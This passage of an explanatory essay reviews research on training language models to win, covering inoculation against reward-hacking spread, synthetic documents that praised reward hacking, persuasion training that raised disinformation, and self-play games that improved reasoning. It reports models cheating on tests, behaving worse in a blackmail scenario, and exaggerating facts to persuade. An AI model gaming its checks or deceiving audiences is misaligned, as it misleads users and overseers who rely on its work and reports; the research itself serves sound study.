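The inoculated models received an extra instruction that included the sentence "Your only goal is to pass the tests". They also learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. This result is odd from Kissinger's point of view, because the models told they had a single purpose behaved better everywhere else.

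A likely explanation is that the instruction changed what cheating meant. The model was doing as it was told, whereas without the instruction every successful cheat also rewarded it for doing something it had reason to think people didn't want. The reward was the same in both cases, so it didn't by itself determine what the model would do later. Turner's argument and the agent that ignored its coin support the same conclusion.

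Inoculation may not work for every model. Jose and Stastny cite another 2026 replication, by Golechha and colleagues, who also saw cheating spread but found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. The two studies used different training environments, so it isn't clear why their results differed.

Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the spread before reinforcement learning began by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, kept to this view in debates and approved more of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents.

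They suspect that the documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour instead of breaking it. The documents alone had already made the model do worse in the blackmail situation. So a model's statements about an aim may be a poor guide to how further training will affect it, which also makes it harder to discover a language model's goals by asking.

The effect doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which models trained on examples of harmless cheating found new ways to cheat in other tasks, and sometimes behaved badly in broader ways too. This comes closest to what Kissinger feared, since a habit of pursuing the score spread beyond the task where the model learned it. But the habit appears only in some situations, and a sentence of instruction during training could stop it.

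### Training a model to win over an audience

A score can cause trouble even without a loophole. If it measures how many people a message persuades, a false claim can raise it just as well as a true one. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for buyers, voters and social-media users. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

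For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between the messages, and the model then trained on the one most characters preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave.

The clearest case was Qwen's social-media posts. After training with the audience's reasons, the model won 57.5% of contests against its untrained version. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. One news story said a bombing had killed at least 78 people, but the trained model's post put the number at 80.

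Misconduct rose in nine of the ten comparisons that El and Zou highlight. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social-media posts, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training, even though the posts became slightly more popular. So competition for an audience doesn't always make a model less truthful.

The paper's summary makes the trade-off look worse than some of the results do. It reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the other gained 5.9 points and raised it by 14.0%. The 14.0% increase was from 2.28% to 2.60% of sales pitches, about three more in 1,024, which could easily be due to chance. For elections, the summary pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's increase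 in disinformation.

El and Zou tested whether success with simulated customers carries over to people. Human participants compared pairs of sales pitches and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This supports the claim that such training works on real audiences, but the study didn't test whether participants preferred false claims to true ones.

This objective resembles a win objective because the model is rewarded only when its message beats a competing one. Most of its messages still contained no disinformation by the researchers' measure. The model already had many other tendencies, and training added a slight preference for whatever persuaded the audience.

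### Games that improve general reasoning

Training to win can also have good effects outside the game. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on text versions of three simple games: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. One model played both sides, and the only reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The researchers then tested it on eight sets of maths, science and general knowledge problems that were not part of this training.

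| Model | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the first model's score to 43.4. When the researchers instead trained that model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model, it reached only 39.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that the games taught ways of reasoning that also help with maths, such as checking possible cases one by one or calculating the average result of a choice. Another language model identified both habits in the game transcripts and in the maths solutions.

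A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, raised its win rate from 0% to 62.5% but improved less in general reasoning than a model trained through self-play. It had found ways to beat that particular opponent. In self-play, the opponent improved along with the model, so the win rate stayed close to 50%.

The win reward also needed a correction, because the player who moves first usually has an advantage. The researchers subtracted each side's average result from its reward. If the first player averages +0.2, a win for that player counts as +0.8 and a loss as −1.2. Without this correction, training became unstable and the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, even though it was still rewarded for winning. Its explanations shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average score on the reasoning problems fell from 44% to 40%.

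Part of what the games taught may have been something that ordinary tuning also teaches, rather than new reasoning. The first three models in the table, which had received little or no tuning after text prediction, gained eight points or more, while the other two, which had already been tuned, gained two points or less.

Results from Pig, a dice game, support the same explanation. The untrained Qwen model won 0.2% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training only on tic-tac-toe, which has no dice, it won 97.6%, the same share as the ordinary tuned version. Tic-tac-toe is unlikely to have taught it much about dice, so it probably learned to follow instructions and give its moves in a valid form.

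Two studies disagree about how well such training carries over. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that rewards given only at the end of a game teach tricks that work in that game, and proposes reinforcing the games in which the model reasons more generally. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the simple win reward, used a language model to create 26 new games, and found that the benefit to general reasoning grew with the variety of games.

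*GameSmith* also has a comparison that *SPIRAL* lacked. Li and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one, using the same amount of text from different sources, and tested it on 13 sets of reasoning problems:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitating the larger model on the three *SPIRAL* games | 60.6 |
| Imitating the larger model on reasoning tasks that aren't games | 60.8 |
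| Imitating the larger model on the new games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, and ordinary reasoning tasks worked about as well as the original three games. Self-play then added 2.4 points. The small model began with everything it had learned from predicting text, whereas AlphaZero started from random parameters. These experiments show that training to win can improve a language model's general reasoning, but not that it could have produced that reasoning without that earlier training.
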